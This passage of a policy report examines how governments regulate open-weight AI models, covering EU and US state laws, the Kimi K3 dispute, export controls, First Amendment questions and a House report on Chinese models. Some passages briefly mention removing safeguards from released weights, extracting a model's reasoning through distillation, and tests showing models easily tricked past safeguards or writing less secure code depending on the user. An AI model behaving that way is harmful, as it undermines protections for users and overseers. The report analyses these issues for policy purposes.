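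Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is that large developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether, before publishing a model's weights, a company had tested the model with its safeguards removed. But the weights might have been public for months by the time of the audit.

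### One model under every regime

Suppose a US company with revenue of several billion dollars publishes a model in January 2027 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 500 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations (roughly six per weight per token), a little less than Llama 3.1 405B required.

| Regime | Before release | After release |
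|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Nothing; it is voluntary and reportedly excludes open models | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, and prepare the documentation, copyright policy and training summary | Keep the documents and risk assessment up to date, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing for this model, which is below 10^26 operations | Nothing for this model |
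| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably nothing, since it follows a similar pattern | Probably nothing |

The EU duties start before the model is finished, because the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. The company could try to avoid the AI Act by keeping the model out of the EU. Meta withheld its licence for Llama 4's image-reading models from people and companies based there, but the restriction would not physically stop a European from downloading a copy.

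If the company had used ten times as much computation (3 × 10^26 operations), the state laws would apply too. It would have to publish its framework and risk summary by the time it released the weights, and afterwards report any critical incident it discovered. But no state could require it to get permission before releasing them.

The rules have much less effect on whoever modifies the model next. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model may become responsible for the new version if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to CADE. For this model, a third is 10^25 operations, about 18 times what Meta used to train LLaMA-65B. Someone who strips the safeguards in an afternoon would use far less.

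Before a company publishes a model's weights, it has to consider that others may remove the safeguards, because at that point it can still change the model or keep it private. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a systemic-risk model from the market, but once the weights are public, the order would reach only the copies that the company and its hosting partners still control.

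## Could a government stop open weights from spreading?

The American and European rules work best on a developer who still has the only copy of a model and does business where the rules apply. By 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models came from China. If Washington had forbidden American companies to publish weights, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek or Qwen, so American officials began to ask whether they could also limit the use of foreign models. They could probably stop most large US companies from using a model, but not a criminal who already has a copy.

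### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable ones, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the Trump administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

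Officials had considered limits in 2025 too. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, describes four proposals:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that people need a licence to supply with American technology
- publishing a security warning about the laboratories
- letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
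- restricting the models under the department's powers over supply chains

None took effect, because some officials feared that overregulation would hold back innovation. By July 2026 several opponents of strict regulation had left the government. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had also approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

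White House officials accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Supporters of open models objected, most visibly in the industry's open letter of late July. David Sacks warned that the leading closed laboratories were trying to use the government to eliminate open competitors.

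Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, 11 days after launching the model. Its 2.8 trillion weights made it the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). During those 11 days, only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have kept the weights private.

Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. By 18 November, officials had still "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They were considering a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it wasn't clear whether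 the idea had much support.

### Whom would each measure bind?

| Measure | Who would have to obey | What it would not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Companies operating in the US | Criminals, hobbyists and users abroad |
| Licence or test before release | Developers that the government can penalise | Models published from other countries |
| Export control on weights | People sending weights out of the US | Foreign models |
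| Controls on chips and cloud computing | Chip sellers and data centres | Models that already exist |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Hosting companies in the US | Private copies and foreign websites |
| Action against distillation | Customers of closed models | Abilities that a developer has already copied or built itself |

Congress is considering bans that would cover only the government and its suppliers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of 1 October that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would require similar rules for the Defense Department, and would also cover models made from a restricted one by fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or distillation. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

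Inspectors would struggle to enforce the rule on derived models. Anysphere built Composer 2, its main coding model, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model. Distilled models would be harder to trace than fine-tuned ones, which keep most of the original's weights. A distilled model may share none of those weights, so an inspector would need records of its training data.

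Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that a complete ban on downloadable models could be nearly impossible to enforce. But even a partial ban could affect the market. Airbnb, which has lawyers and shareholders, would presumably obey, while a fraudster already breaking the law would not. As Amodei had pointed out, a ban would therefore reduce American businesses' dependence on China much more than it would reduce misuse.

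The Just Security article proposed letting companies offer a model in the United States only after it passed tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would give developers who want American customers a reason to cooperate. Governments can test a foreign model before its weights are released if the developer first offers it as a service. British and American testers published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power to stop the release, whatever they found.

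**Hosting platforms.** At 4 bits per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so most people will use it through a hosting company. This makes hosts a better target for regulation than individual users. The executive order that officials considered in 2025 would have required hosts to guarantee a Chinese model's security. Testers can miss a backdoor, so no host could honestly give that guarantee, and the requirement would probably have worked as a ban.

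Customers who lost an American host might turn to Moonshot's own service, which could send their data to China. Governments could also order sites such as Hugging Face to remove the files, but the LLaMA leak showed how easily people can share weights by torrent. Smaller models would be even harder to contain, because people can run them at home.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres outside China. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

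The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The Nvidia A100 chips that Meta used for LLaMA-65B perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each counts for 4,992. Meta's 2,048 chips come to about 10.2 million, a little below the threshold. A Chinese company could still rent a cluster of that size from a data centre abroad, but training a model like K3 on it would take far longer.

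Chip controls can slow the next model but can't affect weights that are already public. They may also encourage publication. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted that Chinese startups lack enough chips to serve users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those users. Chinese chips are also becoming an alternative to the restricted ones, at least for running models. Alibaba and a platform using Huawei's chips had made their systems compatible with K3 by 28 July.

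**Distillation.** In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions in July. To make distillation harder, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and stopped customers from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that its measures had cut the amount of reasoning customers could extract by 90% to 99%.

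In the Associated Press article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorised distillation among ordinary requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Anthropic reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its detector. If that rate applied to accounts, a provider with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. Distillers can also move to a supplier with weaker defences, so Anthropic urged other companies to adopt defences similar to its own.

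### Export controls and published information

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so American controls on weights would do nothing to keep K3 out. They could only stop American developers from sending their own weights abroad. The current rules, the Export Administration Regulations, largely exempt published weights because they generally don't cover information and software that anyone can get and is free to pass on. A developer could therefore need a licence to send controlled weights privately to a foreign company but not to publish them online.

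The exemption protects ordinary science. Without it, a researcher might need a licence to publish a paper that foreigners could read. It also reflects a practical limit, since a licence can't keep information from foreigners once it is public.

In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first and only US export control written specifically for model weights. It exempted published weights and covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the control, as Morrison Foerster explained.

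The government has had more success using export controls to switch off closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have obeyed such an order.

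The Entity List is also weaker against open models than its reputation suggests, because it mainly restricts what people may supply to a company, not what they may download from it. Axios wrote that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence. But Z.ai has been listed under its older name, Zhipu, since January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use the company's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack of July 2026. The list can still discourage use, since a cautious company might avoid a listed developer.

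### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

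The closest precedent is encryption software, which the United States once regulated as a weapon. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before the judges could decide. That year another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

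Weights are harder than source code to defend as speech. A programmer can learn how a method works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Supporters of open release can reply that researchers publish weights to communicate their results and that other researchers study them. They can also point out that the First Amendment protects music, even though a recording is unreadable without a machine.

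Even if weights count as speech, the government could regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at the program's function. Under this reasoning, a rule against publishing models that can write working exploits would be more likely to survive than a ban on publishing weights in general. Guaranteeing publishers a quick decision and a right of appeal would probably help too, since the Bernstein panel objected to the lack of both.

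Moonshot, being in China, has no First Amendment rights, but its American users might have a right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about a copy of the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad.

Congress has also barred presidents from using their main emergency economic power to block imports of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts relied on this limit when they stopped Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The same limit could hinder an order against Chinese models, although no court has decided whether weights are informational materials.

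Congress itself has more freedom. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, which is a weaker argument against a model that runs on an American server.

### The House report of 20 November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China called their joint report "Beijing's AI Playbook", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees examined where Chinese open models came from, how developers trained them, and whether American models were a good enough alternative, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

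The lawmakers' evidence about businesses came from documents and briefings provided by three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported the details. Airbnb used customised Qwen models in an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere was selling Composer 2 under its own name.

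The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner reached five findings:

1. Americans already use Chinese open models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
2. Businesses choose the models for their price, flexibility and performance, and the United States has no competitive alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models, and American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data.
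4. China is deliberately using open models to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for them.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The report has 12 recommendations. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the main ones include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for tracing a model's origin, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, which is much narrower than a ban on business use.

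Another recommendation is an "AI bill of materials", a list that would show buyers which models a product contains. It would help with the problem that Composer 2 exposed, but only if companies filled it in honestly and in full, and the existing documentation for models on Hugging Face has large gaps.

There is good evidence of widespread use, but mixed evidence of dependence. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases can't show how dependent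 American business as a whole is.

Independent tests give the fifth finding some support. The Manhattan Institute cited a test that found Chinese models far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and noted that several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. A company can test for known problems of this kind before it deploys a model, but it can't be sure of finding them all.

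Chinese critics attacked the investigation before it was over. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the warning fits the committees' own second finding. If businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good, taking them away without a replacement will leave those businesses with higher prices or worse models.

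Congress and American companies are trying to provide alternatives to Chinese open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (September 2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October, Reflection AI, a US startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam. Better American models could reduce the use of Chinese ones without anyone policing downloads. They would not reduce misuse, and could increase it if developers release them without good safeguards.

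### Will China keep publishing?

The Chinese government could stop the most capable open models more easily than the American government could, because the models' developers are in China, but it has not done so. Xi Jinping said in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that "we must … encourage open source and openness", and some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights.

Webster thought they had read too much into Xi's speech. Xi's second point was to keep AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of it. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 Chinese plan, before modern language models existed. In Webster's view, Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against security.

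China benefits from publishing open weights, which puts its technology into products around the world, attracts investors and talent to its startups, and undercuts expensive American models. Webster doubted that China would stop out of fear of dissidents, because it already monitors its internet closely and the largest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible reason to stop, since a model that can break into South Korean banks can also break into Chinese ones.

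Some reports suggested that Beijing might change course. A week after Xi's speech, Uren reported that the government was apparently considering export restrictions that could include open-weight models. The House committees also cited reports that it had considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. These ideas were still under discussion, and Moonshot published K3 three days after Uren's article.

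The effect on other countries would be gradual. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi runs a version of Qwen fine-tuned on its own records. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the hospital could keep using that version, but it would get no improved versions and would have to fix any new problems itself. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warned that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage over other countries. With downloaded models, that leverage comes from control over the next version. A supplier of a closed model can cut customers off immediately, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

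A country that relied on Chinese weights would then have to pay for closed models, train its own at great expense, or switch to open models from another country. American models are the obvious substitute, but the Manhattan Institute noted that American companies decide on each open release separately, so developers who build on one can't count on a successor.
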